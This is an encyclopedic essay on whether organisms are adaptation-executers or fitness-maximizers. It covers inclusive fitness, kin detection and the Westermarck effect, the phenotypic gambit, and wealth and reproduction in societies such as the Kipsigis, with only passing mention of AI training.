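# Organisms as adaptation-executers rather than fitness-maximizers

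## Natural selection, fitness and what it would mean to maximize it

Natural selection spreads the genes whose bearers reproduce best. Around 1990, Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and other evolutionary psychologists denied that animals, including people, therefore behave so as to reproduce as much as they can. On their account, organisms are adaptation-executers, which run inherited mechanisms that made genes spread under past conditions and keep running them whether or not they help now. A fitness-maximizer would instead aim its behavior at the greatest possible fitness in its present circumstances, or reliably adjust its behavior to that end.

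Whether real organisms are better described as adaptation-executers or fitness-maximizers, and under what conditions, matters to several fields. Many predictions in biology, such as how many eggs a bird will lay, assume that animals do about as well as they could. Researchers who study human behavior care about the question because people in industrial societies have far fewer children than they could raise. AI researchers care because training picks among versions of a system by a score, much as natural selection picks among organisms, and they want to know whether the resulting system will pursue that score or something else.

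### Selection and fitness

A gene is a stretch of DNA that an organism inherits and passes on, and many genes come in several variants, or alleles. Selection occurs when individuals differ in ways that their offspring tend to inherit and that affect how many offspring they leave. Given time, even a small advantage is enough to make an allele common. In a simple model where offspring copy a single parent, an allele that starts in one individual out of a thousand and gives its bearers 1 percent more offspring than the rest spreads to half the population in about 700 generations.

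Natural selection is differential reproduction that happens because of differences in design, as the anthropologist Donald Symons (1990) insists in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*. When differences in reproduction arise by chance, biologists call the resulting change drift. If a landslide happens to kill most of the brown beetles on a hill, for example, green beetles become more common even though their color did not help them survive.

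According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness*, most philosophers of biology define an individual's fitness as a probabilistic disposition, like fragility. A glass can be fragile and never break, and a very fit animal can have bad luck and never reproduce. This definition is their answer to critics of Darwin who have long said that "the survival of the fittest" is a tautology, which it would be if "the fittest" meant those who leave the most offspring. Symons adopts a related definition from the biologist Alan Grafen, in which the fitness of a design is the average number of offspring that animals of that design produce. One animal's number of offspring is then only a single, noisy piece of evidence about the fitness of its design.

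Even the average is not quite right. The philosopher Robert Brandon imagined one organism that has two offspring every year and another that alternates between one and three. Both average two. But descendants multiply, so over ten generations the steady line grows to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, while the erratic line grows to 3⁵, or 243. (The encyclopedia prints 512 for the steady line, which is one doubling short.) Brandon therefore wrote fitness as an expected value with a correction:

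A = Σ P(Qᵢ) · Qᵢ − f(E, σ²)

Here the Qᵢ are the possible numbers of offspring, P(Qᵢ) is the probability of each, and f is a penalty that depends on the environment E and on the variance σ². Biologists have to work out the form of the penalty case by case. For most of what follows, fitness can be taken to mean the expected reproductive success of a design.

### Inclusive fitness

Genes also spread through relatives, who carry copies of them. The biologist William Hamilton built this into the theory in 1964 with the idea of inclusive fitness. As Levin and Grafen (2019), in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, define it, one begins with the offspring an individual would have without any social interaction. One then adds the effects of its behavior on everybody's offspring, its own included, and weights each effect by relatedness. Relatedness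 measures genetic similarity: 1 to oneself, 0 to a random member of the population, and normally ½ to a full sibling or one's own child. Hamilton's rule follows. A trait that costs its bearer c offspring, and gives b extra offspring to others of relatedness r, spreads if

rb − c > 0

Tough Little Birds' *Featured paper* (2012) works through an example of inclusive fitness in wild turkeys. Some males court females in pairs of brothers, and only the dominant brother mates. Males who courted alone had an average of 0.9 chicks, and dominant males with a helper had 6.1 more than that. The helper therefore gives up 0.9 chicks of his own and gains ½ × 6.1, or 3.05, through his brother, so helping raises his inclusive fitness even though he fathers no chicks. The dominant brother can't also count the 6.1 extra chicks toward his own inclusive fitness, because the definition excludes the effects of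 other individuals' help. Counting them twice is a common mistake. The calculation credits every extra chick to the helper, though males who become dominant may be better at courting anyway. This hardly affects the conclusion, because helping raises the helper's inclusive fitness as long as it adds more than 1.8 chicks.

Hamilton's rule in this simple form assumes that effects add up. Two hunters may bring home more than twice as much as one, and then it isn't obvious how much of the surplus each of them caused. Levin and Grafen accept this difficulty and regard inclusive fitness as an approximation that field biologists could hardly do without. In *The general version of Hamilton's rule* (2025), the economist Matthijs van Veelen derives a family of rules that allows for many kinds of interaction, with simpler rules nested inside it. The dispute affects how exactly we can specify the quantity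 that organisms supposedly maximize, but not the basic point that helping kin can spread genes.

### Adaptation, and why against how

An adaptation is a trait that exists because, in past generations, it made its bearers' genes spread better than the alternatives did. A trait is adaptive if it raises its bearer's fitness now. Traits are often both, but they can be either one without the other. Symons gives fever as an example. Even if fever evolved to fight infection, the animals with the highest fevers may well leave fewer offspring than animals with none, because the animals without fever were never sick. A survey of offspring would make fever look like a defect. Symons looks instead for signs of design, such as the precision and economy with which a lens focuses light on the retina.

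The conditions relevant to an adaptation are those in which selection shaped it, known as its ancestral environment. This is a statistical composite of the features that mattered for that trait, not a single place or date, so two species of monkey in the same trees can have different ancestral environments.

Biologists often distinguish between ultimate and proximate explanations of a trait. An ultimate explanation describes why the trait evolved, based on its past effects on the spread of genes. A proximate explanation describes how the trait works in the living animal, through hormones, nerves, cues and desires. The two are compatible, but knowing one may reveal very little about the other.

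An animal can raise its inclusive fitness without having more offspring of its own. Red squirrels in the Yukon live alone and defend territories, yet a mother will occasionally nurse an orphaned pup from another litter. *Adopting kin enhances inclusive fitness in asocial red squirrels* (Gorrell, McAdam and colleagues, 2010) found five adoptions of known ancestry among 2,230 litters over 19 years. All five adopters were relatives of the orphan, although unrelated nursing females lived close by in every case. By chance alone, all five would be relatives about 1 percent of the time.

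The researchers could also estimate every term in Hamilton's rule. One mother had just lost her own litter. An orphan raised alone had roughly a 35 percent chance of living until spring, and she was related to it by at least ¼, so adopting it gained her 0.088 and harmed no pups of her own. She adopted it. Another mother, related to an orphan by at least ⅛, already had three pups, and a fourth would have lowered their survival. Weighted by her relatedness of ½ to them, that loss came to about 0.053, against a gain of about 0.031. She did not adopt, and the rule also fits the one other case in which a relative passed up an orphan. The fit is impressive, but there were only five adoptions, and two of them clear the threshold by just 0.0002, so a slightly different survival estimate would reverse the result for those two.

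Gorrell and colleagues did not know how a squirrel tells kin from strangers. In earlier experiments that swapped pups between nests, mothers raised the foster pups just as well as their own, which suggests that they do not recognize kin by inspecting the pup. Gorrell and colleagues guess that a mother recognizes the orphan's dead mother, a neighbor she had known. If so, a squirrel that reacts to a familiar neighbor could make much the same adoptions as one that computed rb − c, and it would be hard to tell the two apart from a record of adoptions. Selection works on the mechanism in either case. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology* explains, animals inherit genes that help to build whatever produces their acts, not the acts themselves.

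### Three claims in one phrase

"Organisms maximize fitness" can mean at least three things, and much of the quarrel comes from sliding between them.

**The selection claim** is that selection tends to favor fitter designs in populations over generations. Few biologists would dispute this loose version. The stronger claim that selection reliably raises a population's average fitness is wrong, as the philosopher Jonathan Birch points out in *Fitness maximization*. For example, a taller tree takes light from its neighbors, so height spreads until every tree uses energy to grow a tall trunk and none gets more light than before. A high average also does not mean that each individual is well designed. One copy of the sickle-cell allele protects against malaria, while two copies cause anemia. When two parents with one copy each have children, a quarter of the children on average inherit two. In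 the standard model, the allele settles at a low frequency that maximizes average fitness, but some people still have anemia and others have no protection.

**The as-if claim** is that individual animals behave as if they were trying to maximize their inclusive fitness, within the options open to them, so a biologist can predict what they do by working out the best option. The method does not require the animal to reason; a plant that bends toward a window also behaves as if it wanted light. Birch regards the method as a bet that genetic details will not interfere, good for producing hypotheses but too weak to establish them. Levin and Grafen trust it more. The cautious version of the claim covers only conditions that have lasted long enough for selection to adapt animals to them. A bolder version covers whatever circumstances the animal now meets, and this is the version that makes an organism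 a fitness-maximizer in the sense defined above.

**The pursuit claim** is that an animal has an internal representation of fitness, or reproductive success, possibly an unconscious one, and chooses actions for their expected effect on it. John and S. J. Crook, who studied Tibetan families in which several men share a wife, wrote in 1988 that humans are "endeavouring consciously or unconsciously to optimize their reproductive success." In the same volume, the anthropologist Robin Dunbar proposed that varied social systems might all express one underlying rule, such as "Maximize the number of offspring you rear to maturity." Either sentence could be shorthand for the as-if claim, but read literally, both are stronger claims, and Symons denies that a brain could contain any such general rule.

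Neither claim about individuals implies the other. An animal could try to have offspring and be bad at it, or reproduce very successfully by following cues that have no obvious connection to offspring.

### The taste for sugar

For most of human history, sweet foods were ripe fruit or honey, and both provided energy, which was hard to come by. Under each of the three claims, we would expect a forager who found honey to eat all of it. Now suppose sugar becomes so cheap that anyone can eat it all day.

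The selection claim predicts that a weaker taste for sugar should spread over many generations, but only if people differ genetically in how much they like it and those who like it most leave fewer descendants. It makes no prediction about what people alive today will eat. At the 1 percent advantage used earlier, and 25 years to a generation, the weaker taste would take about 17,000 years to go from one person in a thousand to half of humanity.

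The bolder as-if claim predicts that living people's appetite for sugar should fall off at the point where eating more would leave them with fewer descendants. Health matters only so far as it affects that number. A man who raises four children and develops diabetes at sixty has lost little by this measure, so a count of overweight people does not refute the claim. Refuting it would take evidence that people go on eating sugar even when this reduces the number of children they raise or the help they give their kin. The cautious version makes no prediction here, since supermarkets are too new for selection to have adapted appetite to them.

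If people pursued fitness as a goal, their desires would also respond to information about it. Someone who learned that eating sugar would leave her with one fewer child should lose interest in sugar as soon as she believed it. A calorie-free sweetener should not appeal to her at all, because it does nothing for her fitness.

An adaptation-executer with an inherited liking for sweetness would behave differently again, because its appetite responds to taste. It should eat more sugar as sugar gets cheaper, and should like the sweetener too. Learning of the harm might lead it to eat less, but would not make sugar taste any worse. Symons, who holds that the taste for sugar "is an adaptation whether or not it is currently adaptive," therefore suggested that the sugar, salt and fat in fast food may be a better guide to what human appetite responds to than the diet of hunter-gatherers.

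## The case that organisms execute adaptations

Symons's remark about sugar is part of a larger argument that goes back to the evolutionary biologist George Williams. In *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966), Williams criticized colleagues who wrote as though evolution could prepare a species for future conditions. He also thought the number of offspring an animal leaves was a rather trivial thing to study, and wrote that biologists ought to explain "design for survival" instead.

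In 1987, Symons and, in a separate paper, Cosmides and Tooby applied this criticism to researchers who explained human customs by their effects on people's reproductive success. Tooby and Cosmides (1989), in *Evolutionary Psychology and the Generation of Culture, Part I*, added that evolutionary theory explains where human nature came from, which is not the same as describing it. All three argued their case at length in 1990. The view gets its name from a sentence on page 54 of a chapter by Tooby and Cosmides (1992), *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*: "Individual organisms are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers." Many AI researchers know it from a 2007 essay by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky.

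### Past selection and present behavior

Tooby and Cosmides (1990) argue in *The Past Explains the Present* that the present effects of a trait cannot explain why an animal has it. An animal's genome is fixed at conception. The genes in it became common because of their effects in earlier generations, before the conditions this animal would face existed. How well the animal does now will affect which genes are common in the future, but it cannot change how the animal was built.

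An animal's behavior could suit its present circumstances by luck. If it isn't luck, some mechanism in the animal produces the behavior, and selection is the only natural process known to build complex mechanisms that work. So the mechanism is an adaptation to past conditions, and it works now only because the present resembles the past in the ways the mechanism depends on. Tooby and Cosmides conclude that a good match between behavior and present fitness explains nothing by itself. They compare it to the match between the coastlines on either side of the Atlantic, which geologists noticed but could not explain until they had plate tectonics.

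This does not rule out the view that people maximize fitness. Someone who holds that view can agree that past selection built every mechanism in the human mind, and add that these mechanisms are flexible enough to cope with new conditions about as well as old ones. We have to study the mechanisms to find out whether they are that flexible. Tooby and Cosmides do not claim that modern behavior must be maladaptive. They think that whether it is adaptive varies from case to case and has no bearing on why people behave as they do.

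### Evolution is not psychology

Tooby and Cosmides attribute many biologists' focus on present consequences to a habit of thought. People predict each other by asking what the other person wants, and they easily extend this to things that want nothing. Tooby and Cosmides report that even physicists will say a muon "wants to decay." Selection invites the same treatment because designs that reproduce poorly disappear, so over time a population moves toward designs that reproduce well, as if it were aiming at them. It is then easy to think that if spreading genes is the "goal" of evolution, it must be the goal of animals too. But selection sorts designs over many generations, whereas an animal's nervous system produces its choices in the moment, and the two processes need not share a goal.

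The 1992 chapter gives the example of a woman named Susan who salts her eggs. A researcher who has confused the two processes asks how this increases Susan's fitness. Tooby and Cosmides would ask what mechanism gives people a taste for salt, and how that mechanism suited how much salt the body needed and how available it was during the Pleistocene, the long epoch that ended shortly before farming began.

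Tooby and Cosmides also accuse their rivals of a kind of Lamarckism. The naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck believed that animals acquire useful changes during their lives by striving, and pass them on. If people adjusted their behavior to maximize fitness in every new situation, they would need to inherit only the instruction to maximize fitness. Tooby and Cosmides admit that nobody would endorse the view in this form, so it is a poor description of what their rivals believe. The accusation still exposes a real gap, because researchers who reported that a custom raised fitness seldom explained what in people's minds had produced it.

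### Five levels of explanation

Tooby and Cosmides divide the explanation of any behavior into five levels to keep evolution and psychology separate. They illustrate the levels by explaining why people avoid sex with close relatives.

1. The first level is the general theory of evolution. Relatives often carry the same harmful recessive alleles, which do their damage in a child who inherits two copies, so inbreeding tends to produce less fit offspring.
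2. The second is the selection pressures that a species met in its own past. Human foragers lived in groups where incest was a real possibility. No one could see relatedness directly, but children who grew up in close contact were usually siblings.
3. The third is the adaptation that resulted. Tooby and Cosmides propose a mechanism that registers close contact in early childhood and dampens sexual interest later. The Finnish anthropologist Edward Westermarck had suggested something similar in 1891.
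4. The fourth is the environment in which a particular person grows up. In the kibbutzim, collective communities in Israel, unrelated boys and girls spent their childhood together in small groups.
5. The fifth is what the person then does. Given the kibbutz childhood as input, the mechanism should make unrelated people lose sexual interest in each other, although they would be perfectly suitable partners.

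On this account, the kibbutz children treated each other as siblings because they had met the cue that used to identify siblings. The explanation doesn't depend on whether this helped or harmed their fitness. A researcher who skips the second and third levels would have to look for some hidden benefit. As a parody, Tooby and Cosmides suggest that people prefer to marry strangers because strangers are easier to deceive. They say one can always find such a benefit with enough ingenuity. They think mistakes like the kibbutz children's are at least as useful as successes for learning how a mechanism works. Linguists use children's errors in the same way to study how grammar is learned.

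### Did the kibbutz children lose interest?

The evidence for this example came mostly from two unusual kinds of upbringing. In 1971 the anthropologist Joseph Shepher published a study of marriage in kibbutz peer groups, whose members rarely married each other. Another anthropologist, Arthur Wolf, studied "minor marriages" in Taiwan, in which a family adopted a young girl and raised her to marry their son. Wolf treats both customs as natural experiments in *Incest Avoidance and the Incest Taboos*.

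Wolf compared the fertility and divorce rates of more than 14,000 marriages. Couples who first met on their wedding day had 25 percent more children than couples in minor marriages, and minor marriages ended in divorce two and a half times as often. The younger the girl was at adoption, the fewer children she tended to have and the more likely she was to divorce, especially if she was adopted before the age of three.

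Shor and Simchai (2009), in *Incest Avoidance, the Incest Taboo, and Social Cohesion*, review these results and question what they show. Adoption may have hurt the girls, or they may have resented a boy whom his parents treated better. Minor marriages also brought less wealth, ceremony and prestige. Wolf considered such explanations and rejected them. His finding about age at adoption counts against the prestige explanation, since minor marriages brought less prestige whatever the girl's age at adoption. It counts less against resentment, because girls adopted earlier had longer to build it up. Shor and Simchai themselves object that births and divorces are indirect measures of desire, and that even if they do reflect weaker attraction, this falls far short of aversion.

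In long interviews with men and women who had grown up in kibbutz peer groups, Shor and Simchai found that attraction to other members was quite common and aversion was rare. They argue that few members married each other because a love affair threatens everyone's relationships in a small, close-knit group that nobody chose to join, so people hold back. Maryanski, Sanderson and Russell criticized the study, and Shor and Simchai defended it in *Exposing the Myth of Sexual Aversion in the Israeli Kibbutzim* (2012).

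Interviews are more direct evidence of desire than marriage records, although they depend on what people remember and will admit. If Shor and Simchai are right, the best-known example of this adaptation misfiring becomes much less convincing. Their results are still compatible with a weaker effect, in which growing up together reduces attraction without removing it. They also don't undermine the method of five levels, which would only need a better example.

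### How people recognize siblings

Actual siblings provide one. Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007), in *The architecture of human kin detection*, began with a puzzle. A child cannot learn from experience which cues indicate kinship, because testing a cue would require knowing already who the child's relatives are. They infer that the mind comes equipped with certain cues, and that these must be ones that worked for human ancestors. (Parents can also simply tell a child who its siblings are, a possibility they tested separately.)

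They predicted two cues. The first is seeing one's own mother care for a newborn, which is strong evidence that the baby is a sibling. Only older children can use this cue, since a younger child was not alive when its older siblings were born. The second is the number of years that two children live in the same home while their parents look after them. A younger child should rely on this second cue, and an older child should ignore it and use the first, which is more reliable.

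In a set of studies, researchers asked more than 600 people how much they helped a particular sibling, how disgusting they found the thought of sex with that sibling, and how wrong they thought incest between other siblings was. The answers followed the prediction. People who had lived longer with an older sibling reported more help, more disgust and stronger condemnation. People who had seen their mother care for the sibling as a baby reported high levels of help and disgust however long the two had lived together. In 128 pairs of an older and a younger sibling, the correlation between having seen the mother with the baby and how much the older one helped was 0.32, and it fell only to 0.22 when the researchers controlled for years together. The correlation between years together and help was 0.24, and it fell to 0.04 when they controlled for having seen the mother with the baby.

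The number of years people had lived with a sibling predicted most of their responses better than whether they believed the sibling was a blood relative. Even people who believed a sibling was adopted or a stepsibling helped that sibling more, and felt more sexual aversion toward them, the longer they had lived together. This is evidence against the pursuit claim, because someone pursuing inclusive fitness would use the best available information, and would give less weight to twenty years of living together after learning that a brother was adopted.

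The study was correlational and relied on questionnaires, and living together could make siblings fond of each other for reasons unrelated to kinship. Lieberman and colleagues found that condemnation of incest rose with the years people had lived with a sibling of the opposite sex, but not with the years they had lived with one of the same sex. That difference would be hard to explain as an effect of a stable or traditional family. It is a good check, but it rests on only 30 people.

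The study also corrected Tooby and Cosmides's 1990 account, which described a mechanism that responds to contact in the first several years of life. In the new data, the total number of years together predicted people's responses better than the age at which living together began. There may have seemed to be an early critical period because some older siblings had seen their mother with the newborn, a cue available only if two children live together from the younger one's birth.

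### Can anyone know the ancestral environment?

All this depends on claims about the past, for example that ancestral mothers cared for their own babies and that siblings usually grew up together. The anthropologist Paul Turke objected that no one can observe ancestral conditions, and that evolutionary psychologists portray them as uniform.

Tooby and Cosmides reject the charge that they assume a uniform past, because their ancestral environment is a statistical composite, which can include variation. It weights each past condition by how common it was and how much it affected fitness. If the temperature in a species' past averaged 31.2 degrees with a standard deviation of 8.1, both numbers belong in the composite, and an adaptation may reflect both. For language, the composite covers the period from the first traces of the ability to its present form, which is far more recent than the period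 that shaped the eye. Symons adds that calling a species' environment novel means only that at least one relevant feature has moved outside its long-term range, and other features may be unchanged. Tooby and Cosmides did invite the misunderstanding about uniformity, though, by using "Pleistocene" as shorthand for the human ancestral environment.

To the objection that too little is known about the past, Tooby and Cosmides reply that much of it is still here, including light, chemistry, parasites and the need to find a mate of the other sex. Adaptations are also evidence of past conditions, since eyes show that an animal's ancestors lived in light and immune systems show that they faced disease. Tooby and Cosmides argue that this reasoning isn't circular, even though the past is also supposed to help identify adaptations, because inferences from many adaptations in many species constrain each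 other, much as several equations together can fix several unknowns.

That works well for eyes, because nobody doubts what they are for. It is much less convincing for another of their examples, the claim that male sexual jealousy shows ancestral women were sometimes unfaithful. A critic who doubts that jealousy evolved as a response to infidelity has no reason to accept the conclusion about ancestral women.

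Turke also asked why the last 500 generations should matter less than the 500 before them. Tooby and Cosmides say they matter no less, but that the right comparison is with the last 50,000, which matter a hundred times more. This counts every generation equally, which is reasonable for complex adaptations that need many genetic changes. A change in a single gene can spread faster, and Tooby and Cosmides accept that some herding peoples have evolved the ability to digest milk as adults since the Pleistocene. How far back to look therefore depends on the trait.

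### Why not just count offspring?

Researchers who think too little is known about the past can measure whether a trait is associated with having more offspring today. Symons argues that this is a poor test of adaptation, partly because it is often pointless. The lens of the eye is plainly built for focusing, and a survey showing that nearsighted people have just as many children as others would not change anyone's mind about that. He adds that people who step out of the way of trucks probably have more children than people who don't, but that knowing this doesn't help us understand how they see the truck coming.

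In other cases the effect is too small to find. The calculation in the previous section showed that a 1 percent advantage is ample for selection. But if people average two children, with a variance of two, a researcher would need to compare two groups of almost 80,000 people each to detect a 1 percent difference reliably. A trait may also go with having many children because something else causes both, or because it now has a useful effect that it did not evolve for. And a survey of living people omits the dead, who may have died because of the trait.

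Even a clear correlation between a behavior and reproductive success may reveal little about the mind. In 1988 the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon reported that among the Yanomamö of the Amazon, men who had killed had more children, on average, than men of similar age who had not. Symons argues that we can learn almost nothing about the men's psychology from this correlation. They might have had a specific disposition to kill, or they might have been imitating whoever seemed successful, as people do everywhere.

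Tooby and Cosmides add that a person's number of children is the combined result of everything the person does. The human population grew from about five million to five billion in ten thousand years, but better food production and public health account for most, and perhaps all, of that growth. Many other mechanisms could have stopped promoting reproduction in the meantime without this showing in the total.

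Symons prefers to learn from behavior that looks like a mistake. The Efe are foragers in the Ituri Forest of central Africa, where tobacco and cannabis had only recently arrived. According to the anthropologist Robert Bailey, about half of the men and a third of the women smoked, which obviously harmed their health. To get enough to smoke for twelve hours, some people Bailey knew walked four and a half hours to a village, worked there for two hours and walked home. Men who smoked heavily tended to own less, and men who owned less tended to have fewer wives.

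Researchers who expect behavior to maximize fitness would need to find some hidden advantage in smoking. Symons sees no theoretical reason to expect it to be adaptive. He thinks studying how smoked drugs affect the brain may reveal adaptations that evolved for other purposes.

The example is persuasive, but Symons does not report whether smokers had fewer children, and the two correlations don't prove that they did. The Efe's smoking is also weak evidence that people are adaptation-executers if Symons would have been equally unsurprised to learn that smoking was good for them. The claim makes definite predictions only once someone has described a particular adaptation, as Lieberman and colleagues did for siblings.

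### The chess program objection

A critic could accept this evidence and still argue that executing and maximizing are compatible. A chess program only executes instructions, yet it searches for the move that leads to the highest-scoring position. Animals might likewise maximize fitness by executing adaptations.

The objection is right that the two descriptions do not exclude each other. On the same page as their famous sentence, Tooby and Cosmides grant that some evolved mechanisms probably seek goals, such as staying warm or protecting one's infant, but they deny that any mechanism has fitness itself as its goal. So the disagreement is about which quantity guides choice. A chess program chooses its moves by a number that represents how good a position is, and on the pursuit claim, an animal chooses by its fitness in the same way. This does not describe the people who knew that a sibling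 was adopted but responded to their years together.

Symons, like Tooby and Cosmides, goes further and argues that a general fitness-maximizer could not exist. He compares Dunbar's proposed rule, to rear as many offspring as possible, to a chess program that consists only of the rule "win." Tooby and Cosmides argue that an animal needs cues that predict outcomes to make good decisions, but which cue predicts which outcome depends on the environment. Growing up together, for example, indicates kinship among foragers but did not in a kibbutz. Across all possible environments, any cue could go with any outcome, so a rule meant to work in all of them could not rely on any cue and would choose at random. Learning does not solve this problem, because a learner also needs cues to tell success from failure.

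The argument is valid, but it rules out only a mechanism that would work in every possible environment. People live in a much narrower range of environments, and a mechanism could do well across most of it. Turke thought conscious planning came close. Tooby and Cosmides accept that people plan and that planning helped them spread into new habitats, but they maintain that people can plan only toward goals they can recognize, using cues inherited from the past.

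Symons's comparison holds up less well today. In 2017 the AI company DeepMind announced AlphaZero, a program that started with little more than the rules of chess, learned from the results of games against itself, and beat one of the strongest conventional programs. But it needed millions of finished games to do so. An animal has only one life to learn from, and it dies long before anyone could count its descendants.

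## The case that behavior maximizes fitness

People are unusually good at learning from others' experience, and the zoologist Richard Alexander thought selection had made them so. In *Epigenetic Rules and Darwinian Algorithms* (1990), he argues that people who notice what works for their neighbors and copy it will usually raise their fitness, even in situations that are new to them.

Alexander was a leading member of the group Symons called Darwinian anthropologists. Another member, William Irons, wrote in 1979 that evolved tendencies cause human behavior "to assume the form that maximizes inclusive fitness." In 1985 Paul Turke and Laura Betzig formally predicted that people will behave in ways that bring them as much reproductive success as possible, through their children and their other relatives. Robin Dunbar's rule about rearing as many offspring as possible is part of the same tradition.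 Austin Hughes went furthest, in a 1987 passage that Tooby and Cosmides quote, by calling it "very weak methodologically" to explain present behavior by past advantages. Most of these statements are versions of the bolder as-if claim, since they concern fitness in people's present circumstances. The tradition continues today as human behavioral ecology, which applies to people the methods that biologists use on other animals.

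### Genes for good decisions

Symons had argued that the Tibetan custom of several men sharing a wife could not be an adaptation, since even the researchers who called it one did not suppose that Tibetans had genes for it. Alexander agrees that there are no such genes, but he thinks selection favored people who were better at recognizing success and failure, and at weighing the advantages and disadvantages of different ways to marry. Such people would share a wife where this gave them more offspring and marry in some other way elsewhere.

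Alexander illustrates this with his father, a farmer who planted along the contours of his hills, sowed grass in the channels where water ran off, and grew black locust trees for fence posts. Nobody nearby had done any of this. His father found the ideas in farm magazines and university circulars and picked the ones he thought would work on his land, and the neighbors watched to see how he did. Although nobody has genes for grass waterways, Alexander thinks it reasonable to predict that innovations like these will, on average, increase the reproduction of people who adopt them. Some can fail, as the locust trees eventually did because of wood-boring beetles.

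Alexander and Mark Flinn proposed in 1982 that much of culture could work through two simple tendencies, to imitate success and to avoid whatever led to failure. People seem to judge success by wealth, power and rank. For most of history, Alexander argues, these brought better mates and more resources for raising children, so anyone who sought them would tend to reproduce well without thinking about reproduction. He notes that people usually find the idea that their everyday activities serve reproduction ludicrous or offensive.

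So Alexander does not hold the pursuit claim. He agrees with Cosmides and Tooby that "maximize inclusive fitness" could not guide anyone's life without many narrower rules beneath it, and he says that claims about maximizing always carry the qualification "in the environments of history." On his account, people are adaptation-executers whose adaptations are very flexible. He and his critics still disagree about how far that flexibility extends. Copying rich and powerful people raises fitness only as long as those people have more surviving children or grandchildren than others do.

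### The phenotypic gambit

Human behavioral ecologists took their working method from the study of animals. In 1984 the biologist Alan Grafen named its main assumption the phenotypic gambit. An organism's phenotype is its observable traits, including its behavior. The gambit is to study behavior as if every strategy were available and selection had found the best one. Researchers predict that an animal will do whatever is best for its fitness, and postpone the question of how genes and brains produce the behavior.

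Suppose a bird finds ten berries in its first minute at a bush, six in the second, three in the third and one in the fourth. If the next bush is one minute away, the bird should leave after two minutes, because 16 berries in three minutes, including travel, is a better rate than 10 in two or 19 in four. If the next bush is eight minutes away, it should stay for three minutes and take 19 berries in eleven minutes. This is a simple case of the marginal value theorem, published by Eric Charnov in 1976, under which a forager should leave a patch when the yield there drops to the average rate it could get by moving on. Even Tooby and Cosmides accept that foragers approximately follow the theorem.

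The gambit lets a biologist make a precise prediction about the bird without knowing how it decides. It also lets research begin before the genetics is understood. Alexander gives the example of Charles Darwin, who was troubled by worker ants that never reproduce and explained them by the benefit to their family. Darwin knew nothing of genes, and Hamilton worked out the genetic part of the argument 105 years later.

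Grafen has since tried to justify the gambit mathematically. Grafen (2008) compares the Price equation, which describes how selection changes the frequencies of genes, with an optimization program, which describes an individual choosing the best of its possible strategies. He proves links between the two. For example, if all individuals already follow their best strategy, selection will not change any gene's frequency, and no available alternative could spread. These proofs are about strategies that selection can act on. They don't show that an animal will choose well in conditions new to its species.

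The gambit can fail because of genetics, as it does for the sickle-cell allele and for coat color in the Soay sheep of St Kilda, off the west coast of Scotland. Dark sheep are larger than light ones, and larger sheep do better, so a biologist who ignored genes would expect dark sheep to become more common, but they became rarer. In 2008, Jacob Gratten and colleagues attributed this to other genes close to the color gene. Sheep with two copies of the dark allele are less fit than dark sheep with only one, although the two look alike.

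The error is often milder. *Exploring the genetics of nestling personality traits in a wild passerine bird* tested the gambit on blue tits and found it a reasonable approximation overall. But the correlation between aggression and docility was −0.46 in the nestlings' behavior and −0.75 in their genetics, so selection on one trait would change the other more than their behavior suggests.

The brain's limits can also affect behavior, as Nettle, Gibson and colleagues (2013) explain in *Human Behavioral Ecology*. Animals tend to avoid a food source that varies in amount but prefer one that varies in delay, even when a constant source has the same average. The usual optimal foraging models don't predict this. Alex Kacelnik and Melissa Bateson showed in 1996 that the pattern makes sense if animals perceive quantities on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, an even mix of two and six seems like about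 3.5 rather than four. So a source that gives two or six pellets seems worse than one that always gives four, and a wait of two or six seconds seems shorter than a wait of four.

Nettle and colleagues defend the gambit as a first step. Without a model of the best behavior, researchers would not notice that an animal departs from it, and a departure may reveal a constraint they had overlooked. This is good advice for research, but it makes the general claim hard to refute, because researchers can always attribute a failed prediction to some constraint. Alexander recalls George Williams's remark that when a pickup truck won't start, nobody concludes that the laws of physics are wrong. But Alexander concedes that the general theory would be in trouble if unexplained failures kept accumulating.

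### Wealth, wives and children

Darwinian anthropologists first tested the prediction that achieving what people strive for leads to having more children. Irons studied the Yomut, a Turkmen people of northern Iran who live by farming and herding. He divided families into a richer and a poorer half and found that the richer half had more surviving children. Wealth made more difference for men than for women, because rich men married earlier, remarried sooner after a wife's death and more often took a second wife. Turke and Betzig reported that on Ifaluk, a small atoll in Micronesia, men of higher rank and greater wealth also had more children.

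Monique Borgerhoff Mulder made a more detailed study of the Kipsigis of Kenya, who farm and keep cattle. A Kipsigis man pays livestock to his bride's family, and she then lives off his land. *Kipsigis women's preferences for wealthy men* (1990) reports strong correlations between the land a man owned and the number of his wives. To find out whether women were choosing rich men, Borgerhoff Mulder reconstructed the order of marriages among pioneers who settled in enemy territory between 1930 and 1949. Men who could offer a new wife more land were more likely to marry.

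Borgerhoff Mulder's records of 785 births between 1945 and 1990 suggest why land mattered. About 15 percent of the children died before the age of five. Each additional acre available to the mother was associated with a death rate about 2.6 percent lower, with other factors held constant. Children whose mothers had one co-wife died at about 1.8 times the rate of children whose mothers had none. On these estimates, a woman who married a man with one wife would need about 23 more acres to offset the added risk to her children. The model Borgerhoff Mulder was testing assumes this kind of trade-off, in which a bride accepts a co-wife if the husband has enough land.

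The fit was only partial. If every bride had married the man with the most land per wife, a man with four times as much land would have had about four times as many wives. Rich men did attract more wives, but according to Borgerhoff Mulder (2007) they had somewhat fewer than that, which helps to explain why their sons tended to be rich as well.

The direction of causation is also unclear. In *Questioning the Correlational Evidence for Kipsigis Wealth* (1989), the anthropologist Douglas White objected that having several wives might produce both the extra children and the extra wealth. Following marriages year by year partly answers this, because it shows what a man could offer before each wedding. But Borgerhoff Mulder herself later wrote that men who already had many wives tended to claim and protect large plots in the new territory, so having many wives probably did help some men gain land.

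Counting wives is also a crude way to measure success. *Unpacking mating success and testing Bateman's principles in a human population* (Borgerhoff Mulder and Ross, 2019) separates the number of partners a person has from the years spent with them, the timing of the partnerships and the quality of the partners. Timing also matters among the Nyangatom, East African herders. Men who had recently gone on cattle raids had no more wives or children than men who hadn't, but old men who had raided a lot in their youth had more of both.

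In 2016, Christopher von Rueden and Adrian Jaeggi combined 288 results from 33 non-industrial societies and found an average correlation of 0.19 between a man's status and his reproductive success. Higher-status men tend to have more children, as Irons expected, but status accounts for only about 4 percent of the variation in men's reproductive success.

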